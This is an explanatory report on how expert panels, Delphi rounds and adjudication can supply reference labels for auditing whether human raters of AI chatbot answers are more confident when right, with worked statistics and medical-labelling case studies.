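# Expert panels, Delphi rounds and reflective agreement as reference labels for auditing raters' confidence

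## What does an audit of raters' confidence need from a reference label?

Developers of AI chatbots pay people to judge the systems' answers as helpful or unhelpful, harmful or harmless. The developers use these judgements to train later models and to test whether a model is safe to release. Some rating forms also ask how sure the person is. A confidence audit tests whether a rater (the person whose ratings are under examination) states more confidence when right than when wrong. Psychologists call this ability metacognition and have studied it for over a century, mostly with memory tests and visual tasks in which the experimenter knows the right answer.

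An auditor can't know for certain whether a chatbot's reply to a grieving teenager does harm, so they score the rater's judgement against a reference label, which is a verdict treated as correct. This label usually comes from panellists who are not being audited themselves. The scores therefore measure how the rater's confidence relates to the panel's verdicts, and they reflect the rater's grasp of real harm only to the extent that those verdicts match real harm.

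### One rater, one hundred ratings

For example, a rater might read 100 chatbot answers, mark each as harmful or harmless, and state high or low confidence in each mark. The auditor compares the marks with the reference labels.

| | High confidence | Low confidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the reference | 48 | 22 | 70 |
| Does not match | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The rater is right on 80% of the high-confidence ratings and 55% of the low-confidence ones, so the confidence is informative. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, start from this two-by-two table and show that every measure of metacognitive ability reduces to some operation on it. The most relevant one here is AUROC2, the chance that a randomly chosen correct judgement came with more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting half. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100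 ways to pair a correct judgement with an incorrect one. The correct judgement has the higher confidence in 864 of them (48 × 18), and the two tie in 972. That gives (864 + 486)/2,100, or 0.64. With only two confidence levels, (1 + 48/70 − 12/30)/2 gives the same value. An AUROC2 of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information, and 1 means that it separates right from wrong perfectly.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of judgements that are correct at that confidence. It cannot be computed from the words "high" and "low" alone. If the rater says that high means 95% sure and low means 75% sure, the rater is overconfident by 15 points on the high-confidence items and 20 points on the low-confidence items. If the rater had said 80% and 55%, calibration would be perfect. AUROC2 is 0.64 in both cases because it depends only on the order of the confidence levels.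 If the rater had instead said "70%" on all 100 items, calibration would still be perfect, but AUROC2 would be 0.5.

The Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome, mixes the two properties, and Fleming and Lau give the formula that separates them. For the overconfident rater, the score is 0.21 (the variance of the outcomes) plus 0.03 (miscalibration) minus 0.015 (resolution, the spread of accuracy across confidence levels), or about 0.22. Teaching the rater to say 80% and 55% would remove the miscalibration term without changing the resolution. Researchers who study AI models' confidence make the same distinction. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses the area measure because self-reported confidence is often badly scaled, even where its ordering is informative.

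An auditor who wants a score for each rater also needs enough items on which that rater disagrees with the reference, because AUROC2 is undefined for someone who is always right or always wrong. This is a problem on short tests. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment on learning with AI assistants, used a six-item final test, and 64 of the 146 people in its control group were dropped from the analysis for this reason.

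### Meta-d', and why the label enters it twice

AUROC2 rises when the task gets easier, even if the rater's self-knowledge stays the same. Rahnev (2025), in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, tested 17 measures on large existing datasets and found that AUROC2 depended very strongly on task difficulty, with an average effect of more than two standard deviations between the hardest and easiest conditions. A rater who received a batch of obviously harmful answers would look more self-aware than a colleague who received borderline ones.

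Meta-d' is meant to correct for this. It builds on d', the standard signal-detection measure of how well a person tells two kinds of item apart. Suppose the reference labels 50 of the 100 answers harmful and 50 harmless, and the rater is right on 35 of each. The rater then calls 70% of the harmful answers harmful (the hit rate) and 30% of the harmless ones harmful (the false-alarm rate). Converting both rates into standard deviations on a normal curve and subtracting the second from the first gives d' = 0.524 − (−0.524) ≈ 1.05.

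For a given d', the theory predicts how well confidence could separate right from wrong if the person used all the evidence behind the judgement. Meta-d' is the d' that such an ideal observer would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. Since both numbers are in the same units, their ratio measures efficiency. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and 0.7 means that 30% of the evidence was lost between the judgement and the confidence rating. Fitting the model to the example, with high confidence spread evenly over the two verdicts, gives a meta-d' of about 1.26 and a ratio of 1.2. This is above the supposed ideal, but with only a hundred ratings, chance alone can produce such a result.

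The reference label does two jobs in the calculation. It sorts the items into harmful and harmless, which fixes the hit and false-alarm rates and so d'. It also scores each judgement as right or wrong, which fixes the confidence distributions behind meta-d'. AUROC2 on its own uses only the right-or-wrong scoring. Suppose the panel reconsiders a single answer, one that the rater had called harmful with high confidence, and now finds it harmless. A hit turns into a false alarm and d' drops from 1.05 to 0.99. The same rating moves from the confident-and-right cell of the table to the confident-and-wrong cell, so AUROC2 drops from 0.64 to 0.63 and meta-d' falls as well. One changed verdict has moved both halves of the ratio. (How larger numbers of wrong labels distort the scores is a subject of its own.)

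In 2014, Fleming and Lau thought meta-d' was the best measure available. Rahnev found that the ratio removes most of the dependence on difficulty, leaving a small effect in the opposite direction. But when 70 people took the same test on several days, the ratio's test–retest reliability was only 0.23 with 100 trials and 0.42 with 400, on a scale where 1 means that people's scores repeat exactly. Within a single session, reliability was high from 100 trials upwards and poor at 50. An audit with 100 labelled items per rater can therefore reasonably compare groups of raters or rating conditions, but it is a weak basis for ranking individuals.

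Two of the model's other assumptions fit AI ratings poorly. The first is that raters choose between two options, so an auditor must split a five-point helpfulness scale in two, and where the split falls determines which ratings count as errors. The second is that difficulty is roughly constant. But chatbot answers range from obviously dangerous to barely questionable, and pooling them can make confidence seem more closely linked to accuracy than it is.

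### Why helpfulness and harm have no answer key

Unlike the boiling point of a solvent, the right advice can depend on who is asking. Blunt advice to leave a violent partner may save one reader and endanger another, and a rater sees only the text. Even when the reader is specified, people can weigh honesty against comfort, or autonomy against protection, and reach different conclusions without misreading anything. This is framework disagreement, which comes from different standards of judgement and is not necessarily removed by more information.

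*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) shows formally that when an item admits several reasonable ratings, a form that forces one choice loses information even if no rater makes an error. Expertise does not supply a single correct answer either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot responses on mental health after practising the scales together in a 90-minute session. Stanford University's summary of the research, *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing* (2026), reports significant disagreement among the experts and warns that averaging their ratings does not yield a reliable safety evaluation.

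Auditors have four main substitutes for a key:

- **Majority vote:** several people judge each answer alone, and the most common judgement becomes the label.
- **Deliberating panel:** panellists discuss the answers on which they differ until they agree or a further judge decides, a step known as adjudication.
- **Delphi:** panellists fill in repeated anonymous questionnaires, see a summary of the group's answers between rounds, and may revise their own.
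- **Reflective verdict:** the label is the judgement a person holds after more time, more information and the opposing arguments.

The practical guide *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists majority vote and Delphi as ways to combine human graders' judgments of subjective features.

The panel and the raters have to answer the same question, whichever method the auditor picks. If the panel judges harm to a vulnerable reader and the rater judges harm to a typical one, the audit will record differences in instructions as confident errors. This happens in ordinary labelling work. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) traced some odd human labels to annotators who thought that a conversation could belong to only one category of harm, when the scheme allowed several. They labelled conversations as financial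 harm and therefore didn't also label them as non-violent crime.

### How to tell whether panellists agree

An audit should report how much its panellists agreed before any discussion, because a reference label that two panels would set differently is a poor standard for scoring raters. The simplest statistic is percent agreement, the share of items to which two people gave the same label. It can be misleading because two people who label almost everything harmless will agree on most items even if they disagree on the hard cases.

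Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement), where expected agreement is how often two people would agree if each kept their own overall rate of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement equal to chance. The table shows two invented pairs of panellists who each label 100 answers.

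| | Both say harmful | Only one says harmful | Both say harmless | Percent agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is common | 46 | 8 (4 each) | 46 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| Harm is rare | 2 | 8 (4 each) | 90 | 92% | 89% | 0.29 |

Real data show the same pattern. In *SalamahBench* (2026), a safety test for Arabic language models, two annotators agreed on the variety of Arabic in 98.12% of 1,440 responses, yet kappa was only 0.419, because nearly all the responses were in Modern Standard Arabic. They agreed less often on whether a response was safe (85.83%), but kappa was higher, at 0.714.

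Some researchers treat the low value as an artefact. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) describes kappa as deflated when one label is rare, and reports an adjusted version beside it. With two categories, that version equals twice the percent agreement minus 1, which is 0.84 for both rows of the table. For a confidence audit, this adjustment hides how much the panellists disagree about which answers are harmful. In the second row, the panellists flagged ten answers between them, but both flagged only two of those. If the first panellist's verdicts became the reference, six answers would be labelled harmful, including four that the second panellist did not flag. The rater's hit rate would be calculated from those six.

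In the extreme case, where both raters give every item the same label, kappa is undefined. Prakash, Almansoori and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse*, had two researchers code 30 chatbot answers to questions from abuse survivors. Kappa was 0.73 for safety. On accuracy, the two agreed 100% of the time because both rated all 30 answers completely accurate. In the full evaluation, at least 44% of each chatbot's answers fell short on accuracy, so the coders' perfect agreement doesn't show whether they would recognise the same inaccuracies.

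Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works with any number of panellists and with missing ratings, and it can treat a disagreement between "safe" and "dangerous" as worse than one between neighbouring grades. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), experts judged whether texts were politically neutral, with an estimated alpha of 0.72 on the test set and a wide 95% interval from 0.60 to 0.83.

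The usual measure of agreement for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items rather than from the people scoring them. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) uses the version for absolute agreement, which falls when one judge is consistently more generous than another. If two panellists score three answers 2, 3, 4 and 3, 4, 5, their scores correlate perfectly, but their absolute-agreement coefficient is 0.67. This difference matters to an auditor who will later turn scores into "harmful" and "harmless" at a fixed cut-off, because the two panellists' scores can give the same answer different labels.

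All four statistics measure whether a label is reproducible, not whether it is correct. If panellists share a mistake, they will agree on the wrong label.

### Has anyone run such an audit?

Seven searches of preprints, PubMed and the wider web found no published audit that scores raters' confidence about the helpfulness or harm of AI answers against a panel, Delphi or reflective label, though one may exist. The searches did find related studies that each include some parts of such an audit.

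Several studies have human confidence ratings but a different kind of reference. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, collected answers and confidence ratings from over 420 people on questions with answer keys. *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026) compares annotators' confidence with their agreement with an AI judge. When both gave their top confidence rating, they agreed 97.0% of the time, which could mean that both were right or that the same cases were easy for both. Other studies audit a machine's confidence instead. *Is Jev a Good Multilingual Judge?* (2026) scores an AI judge's confidence and finds areas under the curve between 0.682, for choosing the better of two responses, and 0.839, for a yes-or-no check of answers to knowledge questions.

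In two studies experts labeled AI answers, but the participants' confidence ratings were about something else. Prakash and colleagues asked abuse survivors how confident they would feel in following the advice. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) had four physicians grade the accuracy of AI-written medical answers, then asked 98 lay people whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer and how sure they were. For answers by doctors, mean confidence was 3.94 out of 5 for both correct and wrong guesses. The guesses were right only about half the time, which is chance level, so the correct ones were luck and participants had no basis for feeling surer of them. The equal means therefore don't show that participants judged their own confidence badly.

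The study closest in form to such an audit comes from medical education. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, two rheumatologists graded students' diagnoses without knowing which group each student belonged to, and settled their differences by discussion (kappa was 0.79 beforehand). The researchers used the agreed grades as the reference label for checking the students' confidence. Their index, mean confidence minus mean accuracy, detects overconfidence but cannot show whether students were surer of their correct diagnoses. Unlike a diagnosis, a verdict of "harmful" may also have no fact that makes it right or wrong.

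The reference label also needs to be independent of the raters, and this independence is easy to lose. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether 12 experts could spot errors planted in an AI system's scores for teaching videos. A researcher set the correct scores after reading the same experts' earlier ratings, so the experts may have influenced the answers they were tested against. *ProactBench* (2026) may offer the easiest way to a first audit. Its annotators graded AI replies as pass, partial or fail and rated their confidence from 1 to 5, though the planned analysis concerned an AI judge. An auditor could score each annotator's confidence against the other annotators' majority grade.

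## How does a deliberating panel turn disagreement into a label?

A deliberating panel usually works in five steps:

1. Each panellist labels all the items alone.
2. The organiser compares the labels and picks out the items on which they differ.
3. The panellists give their reasons for each disputed label, in a meeting or in writing.
4. Each panellist keeps or changes their label.
5. The organiser records the final label or marks the item "unresolved".

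Items on which everyone agrees at step 1 normally skip the rest and keep their label.

Suppose a chatbot tells a user to stop taking an antidepressant as soon as they feel better. Two panellists mark the answer harmless and one marks it harmful. If the dissenter points out that stopping suddenly can cause withdrawal symptoms, the other two may realise they overlooked this and change their votes. But if all three already knew this and differ over how far a chatbot should steer an adult's choices, they have a framework disagreement, which discussion may only make clearer. In an earlier study of crowd workers classifying texts, Schaekermann and his co-authors found that the chance of settling a dispute depended on the size of the initial disagreement, the reasons for it, and the amount and quality of the discussion.

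Some items need more information before anyone discusses them. Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, had people rate the toxicity of online comments in a way that measured both how unsure each person was and how split the group was. They added context where individuals were unsure, and used deliberation to write new guidelines where the group was split. The guidelines reduced disagreement by 11.2% among the most disputed tenth of comments, compared with 22.2% in a word-similarity task. Adding context to every comment increased disagreement by 3.54%.

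Splitting a broad verdict into separate questions also helps. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) had two annotators judge 120 customer-service episodes on whether the AI agent had handled the task correctly, followed company policy, and been right to change the customer's records or leave them alone. An agent can do what a customer asks and still break the rules, so two people giving a single overall mark might disagree only because they were answering different questions.

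Panels also differ in how they reach the final label. The organiser can take a vote after the discussion, require everyone to agree, or let a senior person decide. In *Reach and implementation of human and AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening models*, for example, a senior retinal specialist settled the differences between an optometrist and an ophthalmologist.

### What discussion changed in two medical tasks

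Detailed records of the procedure come from sleep medicine. A sleep technologist divides a night's recording of brain waves, eye movements and muscle activity into 30-second windows and assigns each to one of five stages, such as waking or REM sleep. Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, put 36 experts into 12 panels of three and gave each panel one patient's recording. Members of the same panel disagreed on 4,543 of the 10,349 windows (44%).

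The experts then took turns online. Each one relabelled every disputed window after seeing the panel's current votes and any written reasons, both shown under pseudonyms. The researchers had turned the official scoring guideline into 36 rules, and experts had to cite at least one for each decision. After every expert had taken one turn, the panel had resolved 2,876 disputes, and 1,667 (37%) remained. Full agreement rose from 56% to 84% of all windows.

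The 37% partly reflects the stopping rule. The expert who went first saw the others' votes but not their reasons, and never got a second turn to respond to them. More rounds might have settled more disputes.

The rules panellists cited also show what they couldn't settle. When only some panellists mentioned slow brain waves in their reasons, the odds that the dispute would stay unresolved were about 170 times higher, other factors being equal. Mixed levels of work experience raised the odds by a factor of only about 1.8. Part of the slow-wave effect is automatic, since an expert who votes for deep sleep will usually cite a rule about slow waves. Still, a similar list of rules for chatbot harm could show an auditor whether panellists differ over a fact, such as a safe dose, or over how much risk is acceptable.

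Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, measured what discussion adds to a majority vote. Three retina specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage caused by diabetes, on a five-step scale. They first worked alone, then discussed every image they disagreed on until all three agreed. Discussion changed the majority grade on 113 of 1,813 images, making 97 more severe and 16 less severe. After discussion, the panel graded 210 images as moderate or worse, of which the majority vote had missed 25 (11.9%).

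"Missed" assumes that the panel's final grade was right, which the researchers had no independent way to test. But many of the differences they studied concerned features a person can point to in the image. Three ophthalmologists outside the panel graded the same images, and their majority grade differed from the panel's on 193. The most common cause was an overlooked microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in a blood vessel (69 images), followed by confusion between signs of disease and marks from dust or the lens (39 images).

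The specialists also changed the standard. The official scale left the boundaries between grades vague, and many disputes disappeared once the three agreed on more precise ones. A panel on chatbot harm would probably do the same, and might decide halfway through that "harmful" includes discouraging someone from seeing a doctor. The panel and the raters would then be answering different questions, so the auditor should give raters the refined definition before they start, or leave out the items that depend on it.

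### Face to face or online, with or without a way to dissent

Getting several experts into one meeting is difficult, so researchers have tested whether panels can work remotely. In *Remote Tool-Based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, Schaekermann, Hammel and colleagues (2019) compared three procedures by having five panels of three retina specialists grade the same 499 images. One panel met in person. In the other four, the specialists took turns online. Two of these panels discussed only the severity grade, and two also used a form that listed individual features of the disease.

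Google Research's summary of the study reports each online panel's agreement with the in-person panel as a weighted kappa, which penalises large gaps between grades more than small ones. It was 0.948 and 0.943 for the panels that discussed only severity, and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with the form. The form's main benefit was that panels using it needed fewer rounds to reach consensus (p < 0.001). The kappas suggest that meeting in person makes little difference to the grades for retinal images. However, they cover all the images, including those on which a panel agreed from the start, so they may overstate agreement on the hard cases.

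The online panels in this study continued until every dispute was resolved, while the sleep panels could finish with windows unresolved. Forced consensus gives the auditor a label for every item, but the recorded verdict is the same whether the last dissenter was persuaded or gave up. One of the sleep experts said of the discussions, "Sometimes I still disagreed. Other times I changed my perspective."

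A panel that is allowed to leave cases unresolved may still resolve all of them. In *Expert Disagreement in Sequential Labeling*, Schaekermann, Law and colleagues brought three sleep technologists together in person to discuss 30 disputed windows. The technologists had no time limit and could declare a window irresolvable, but they reached unanimous decisions on all 30. The 37% that the online panels left unresolved isn't directly comparable, because those experts had one turn each and worked through every disputed window rather than a selection. The face-to-face group may have discussed the windows more thoroughly, or its members may have found it harder to keep disagreeing in front of colleagues.

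An auditor can preserve some of this information by storing each panellist's first and last vote alongside the final label. (How to score raters on items that remain unresolved is a separate problem.)

### Dominance and group polarisation

Dominance means that one panellist's status or manner influences the label more than their reasons do. Before building their online system, Schaekermann and colleagues recorded 106 minutes of face-to-face discussion among three sleep technologists. They noticed jokes about panel members' grading styles and a bias towards the most dominant members and those who seemed most expert. A later video call with the same three people had similar problems, even with a moderator. The researchers therefore hid the experts' identities and switched to written comments. In a pilot with three new panels, these comments were mostly short and free of personal remarks. This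 evidence is useful but comes from one trio, and the researchers did not count how many labels dominance changed.

For the 30 windows discussed in person, Schaekermann and colleagues compared the final labels with each technologist's first votes and found kappas of 0.63, 0.50 and 0.02. One technologist's first votes therefore agreed with the final labels barely more than chance would predict. That person may have deferred to the other two, or may have misread many windows and accepted good arguments. The kappas don't show which happened.

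Discussion can also push a group further in the direction it already leaned, which is called group polarisation. If three panellists first rate an answer's harm as 2, 3 and 3 out of 5 and then settle on 4, the label is more severe than any of their first ratings. There is little evidence on how often this happens in panels that make reference labels. The same paper cites work by Kiesler and Sproull, who found that time limits tend to polarise discussions and reduce the number of arguments people exchange. This is a reason not to rush a panel through a long list.

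The retinopathy results of Krause and colleagues are evidence against polarisation, which would have made the group more certain of its original view. On 80 images, at least two of the three specialists first saw no disease, yet the panel agreed that disease was present. This result may not carry over to judgements of harm, because an outnumbered specialist can point to a spot on the image, while a panellist who weighs autonomy differently from the others has nothing comparable to show them.

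Independent first votes stop the first speaker from influencing everyone's initial judgement. They also let an auditor measure the effects of pressure during the discussion, though they don't remove it. The auditor can count how often each panellist gives way, how often a minority view wins, and how often the final label falls outside the range of the first votes. If one senior member wins nearly every dispute, even when outnumbered, the panel's labels may mostly reflect that member's opinion. Anonymous rounds, as in Delphi, hide that member's status, though a persuasive but mistaken argument can still sway the others.

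### Finding factual errors in medical chatbot answers

*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) applied adjudication to chatbot answers. Reviewers first gave independent labels, which were then compared to find differences. The adjudicators worked alone and read the reviewers' comments, so reasons passed only from reviewers to adjudicators, without the discussion that a deliberating panel would have.

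The researchers collected 541 answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases. They had prompted the chatbot to insert a factual error into 140 of them. Twenty annotators, a mix of medical experts, students training for medical professions and AI researchers, checked the answers section by section. For 1,741 sections, at least two annotators checked the text and all who did agreed that it made a factual claim. They disagreed on whether 402 of these sections (23%) contained an error. They agreed on the other 1,339, and judged all but six of those to be free of errors.

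Agreement that a section was clean turned out to be weak evidence that it was. The researchers also asked GPT-5 to check the sections, and sent 834 to adjudication, including some that had only one annotator.

| Reason for adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| Annotators disagreed with each other | 402 |
| Only the AI judge found an error | 389 |
| The prompt had asked for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
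| Annotators found an error, but the AI judge did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Medical experts and fact-checkers separately reviewed all 834 sections. The medical experts relied on what they knew and on the comments, while the fact-checkers searched for published evidence. The medical experts found errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596, not counting sections on which two adjudicators from the same group disagreed. The two groups' verdicts matched about 73% of the time.

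Some sections went to two adjudicators of the same kind, which shows how repeatable the verdicts were:

| | Both found an error | Both found none | Disagreed | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical experts (114 sections) | 90 | 2 | 22 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Fact-checkers (203 sections) | 118 | 19 | 66 | 67% | about 0.15 |

The medical experts' 81% agreement is barely better than chance, because 202 of their 228 verdicts were "error". At least one expert found no error in 24 sections, but both experts found none in only two of these. An audit would need both labels to be reliable, because a rater who correctly calls a section clean can only get credit if the reference label is "no error". However, these figures come from sections with some sign of a problem, and agreement might be higher in a random sample.

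The questionnaire may also have pushed the medical experts towards finding errors. Only those who had found no error, or who said they needed to do research, had to judge the section again after reading the earlier comments, this time "assuming the comments are correct". The share of judgements that found an error rose from 65% to 85%. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could mislead an adjudicator. An audit panel should let people revise their labels in both directions, and should ask them to check a comment before accepting it.

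The choice of reference label had a large effect on the scores. Against the adjudicated labels, individual annotators found only about a fifth of the errors. The medical experts found 12% and the AI researchers 37%, possibly because only the AI researchers, as non-experts, had to look up a source, though the two groups also saw different sections. Only 2% of the AI judge's error reports counted as correct when the reference was limited to sections on which the annotators were unanimous, compared with 90% against the adjudicated labels. The 90% figure is biased in the AI judge's favor because its reports were used to choose the extra sections for adjudication and the adjudicators read its comments. New AI runs that were not used to choose the sections still reached 81–83%.

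In a confidence audit, annotators who were sure that a section was clean would often go from confidently right to confidently wrong after adjudication.

The panel and the raters should judge the same unit, whether that is a section or a whole answer. When the annotators also rated each answer as a whole, most of the answers with a perfect average rating contained at least one section that the final labels marked as an error.

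### Checking the items that nobody disputed

At least 907 of the 1,741 sections never reached an adjudicator. If the annotators and the AI judge all missed the same error in one of them, the section still counts as clean in the reference. The sleep and retinopathy panels could miss shared errors in the same way, because they reviewed only disputed windows and images. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* tested an algorithm against human graders and, for images without adjudication, used the grade on which the two agreed as the reference. Any mistake that the algorithm and the human shared on those images counted as a correct answer for both.

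An AI judge can find some of these shared mistakes, but only the kinds it can detect. Existing labels can also mark errors where there are none, as well as miss real ones. Cecil and Freedman had medical experts review part of MedExpert, another set of annotated chatbot answers. The experts found errors in 51 of 65 sections that the original annotators had passed and the AI judge had flagged. They found no error in 27 of 59 sections that the annotators had marked as wrong and the AI judge had passed. Some of these reversals may come from a broader definition of error than the original annotators used.

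A confidence audit should therefore include a random sample of undisputed items in the panel's review. Suppose first votes split on 300 of 1,000 chatbot answers and agree on the other 700. The auditor draws 100 of the 700 at random and mixes them with the disputed answers. The panellists shouldn't know which are which, at least until they have recorded a fresh judgement. Cecil and Freedman's adjudicators, by contrast, knew from their instructions that earlier reviewers had found problems in every excerpt, which may have led them to expect an error.

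If the panel overturns 6 of the 100 sampled labels, the best estimate is that 42 of the 700 undisputed labels are wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 20 to 90. If it overturns none, up to about 3% of the undisputed labels (21 answers) could still be wrong. Correcting only the 6 labels would leave the other errors in the reference, so the auditor can instead score raters on the 300 disputed answers and the 100 sampled ones, counting each sampled answer seven times because it represents seven undisputed answers. If a rater was confidently wrong on all 6, those ratings would count as 42 in the confident-and-wrong cell.

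## How do Delphi rounds work, and do they suit value judgements?

The Delphi method replaces the meeting with repeated anonymous questionnaires, so panellists learn what the others think without learning who thinks it.

The Delphi method comes from the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. RAND dates it to the late 1940s and early 1950s and says its purpose was to explore whether a consensus exists among experts. Dalkey (1969) writes in *The Delphi Method* that he and his colleague Olaf Helmer introduced the repeated rounds in 1953. The method had no single original design. Daye (2018), who studied the original reports and RAND's archives, describes designs that kept changing over the first twenty years.

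### Anonymity, feedback and repeated rounds

Delphi studies vary, but most follow roughly these steps:

1. The organiser writes the question and the answer scale, and each panellist answers privately.
2. The organiser works out the median (the middle answer) and the quartiles (the two values that enclose the middle half of the answers).
3. The organiser sends these figures to everyone. Many organisers also ask panellists with unusually high or low answers for their reasons, and circulate an edited version without names.
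4. Each panellist answers again, with or without a change.
5. The organiser repeats steps 2 to 4 until a stopping rule applies, then takes a statistic of the final answers, usually the median, as the group's answer.

Dalkey explains each feature as a remedy for a problem with meetings. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant people. Controlled feedback cuts out what he calls noise, talk that serves the interests of the group or its members rather than helping to solve the problem. The statistical summary reduces the pressure to conform, because the median counts every panellist's answer and the exercise can end without agreement.

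Delphi rounds give the organiser some extra power. Panellists are anonymous to each other but usually not to the organiser, who also decides which reasons to pass on and how to word them. Panellists can't see what the organiser left out, whereas everyone at a meeting can see the chairperson steering it. An auditor who uses Delphi labels should therefore keep the unedited reasons as well as the ratings.

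### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed number of rounds, often two or three. Another common rule is to stop once enough panellists agree, typically 70%. A third is to stop when the answers become stable, for example when fewer than 15% change from one round to the next.

A panel can be stable without agreeing. If five panellists rate an answer's harm at 2 out of 9, four rate it at 8, and nobody changes their rating in the next round, the panel is stable but has no consensus. For an auditor, that stability suggests that further rounds would not settle the item. An organiser who stops only when the panel agrees would send the questionnaire out again, and panellists might eventually agree because they were tired of being asked. This rule also gives the most divisive items the most rounds, which puts the most pressure on panellists to agree about them. Setting a maximum number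 of rounds in advance limits the problem.

A 70% rule also has to specify what panellists must agree on. Seven of nine might agree that an answer is harmful, but they might instead agree that it falls somewhere in the middle of the scale, and the auditor can't score a rater against that.

### The RAND/UCLA nine-point scheme

Clinical trials rarely cover every kind of patient that a doctor sees, so in the 1980s RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed a method for turning such ratings into verdicts on when a medical procedure, such as heart surgery, is worth doing. *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual* (Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues, 2001) describes how panellists read a review of the evidence and then rate the procedure for each of a long list of patient descriptions. The scale runs from 1 (the expected harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9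 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms).

The manual calls this a "modified Delphi". Panellists do the first round at home. For the second, they meet for a day or two with a moderator, and each receives a sheet showing how the panel rated every description, with their own ratings marked. They discuss the ratings and rate again individually. Anonymity is therefore only partial, although the manual tells moderators not to ask an outlier directly why they disagreed with everyone else.

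The moderator doesn't push for consensus. The second round is meant to show whether ratings differed because of a real difference of clinical opinion or because of fatigue or misunderstanding. A chatbot panel likewise needs to separate framework disagreements from slips.

The final ratings give one of three results:

| Result | Median | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate | 7–9 | No disagreement |
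| Uncertain | 4–6 | None |
| Uncertain | Any | Disagreement |
| Inappropriate | 1–3 | No disagreement |

On a nine-member panel, "disagreement" means that at least three panellists rate in the 1–3 band and at least three in the 7–9 band. Panels of 11 to 13 need four at each end, and panels of 14 to 16 need five. The manual separately defines "agreement" on a nine-member panel as no more than two ratings outside the band that contains the median. Many sets of ratings meet neither definition.

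In this scheme, a rating of 5 can mean either that benefits and harms balance or that the panellist can't judge the case, so a form for auditing AI answers should have a separate "cannot judge" box. If a panel has an even number of members, its median can also fall between two bands, at 3.5 or 6.5. Users of the method most often round such a median up, so 6.5 counts as appropriate, which favours the doctor's freedom to act. On a scale where 9 means most harmful, rounding up would favour calling answers harmful. Using an odd number of panellists avoids the need to round.

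### Nine panellists rate one chatbot answer

Suppose an adult tells a chatbot they want to cut off contact with their mother and asks for help with the letter. The chatbot writes a firm, polite letter and asks no questions. Nine panellists rate the answer's harm from 1 (clearly harmless) to 9 (clearly harmful). Some think an adult is entitled to make this decision without being questioned, while others think a responsible adviser would first ask what had happened. After round one, all nine see the median, the quartiles and some anonymous reasons, and then rate again.

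| | Round one | Round two |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 7, 8 | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7 |
| Median | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Number in 1–3, 4–6 and 7–9 | 3, 3 and 3 | 1, 6 and 2 |
| Disagreement under the manual's rule | Yes | No |
| Result | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The standard deviation, a measure of spread, has fallen by about a third, and the panel is no longer in formal disagreement. But the auditor still has no label, because panellists moved from both ends of the scale to the middle, and a middle rating means neither "harmful" nor "harmless".

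The other stopping rules don't help much here. Six of the nine ratings (67%) are now in the middle band, so if one more panellist moved there, the panel would meet a 70% threshold and reach consensus on "uncertain". At least three ratings (33%) must have changed between the rounds, so under a 15% rule the organiser would run a third round. If all nine panellists then chose 5, they would agree perfectly but still not provide a label.

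Whether the panel resolved its disagreement also depends on the definition of disagreement. The manual records several older ones. A strict definition requires at least one rating of 1 and one of 9, so by that standard this panel never disagreed. A relaxed definition requires only one rating in each outer band, so the panel still disagreed after round two.

Fitch and colleagues also present a newer measure that works for panels of any size. It takes the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings and compares it with a threshold:

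threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance between 5 and the midpoint of the two percentiles)

The panel disagrees if the distance between the percentiles is above the threshold. In round one of the example, the percentiles are 3.4 and 6.6. They are 3.2 points apart and their midpoint is 5, which gives a threshold of 2.35, so the panel disagrees. In round two, the percentiles are 4.4 and 6.0. The distance is now 1.6 and the threshold is 2.65, so the panel no longer disagrees. The newer measure and the nine-member rule give the same results for this answer.

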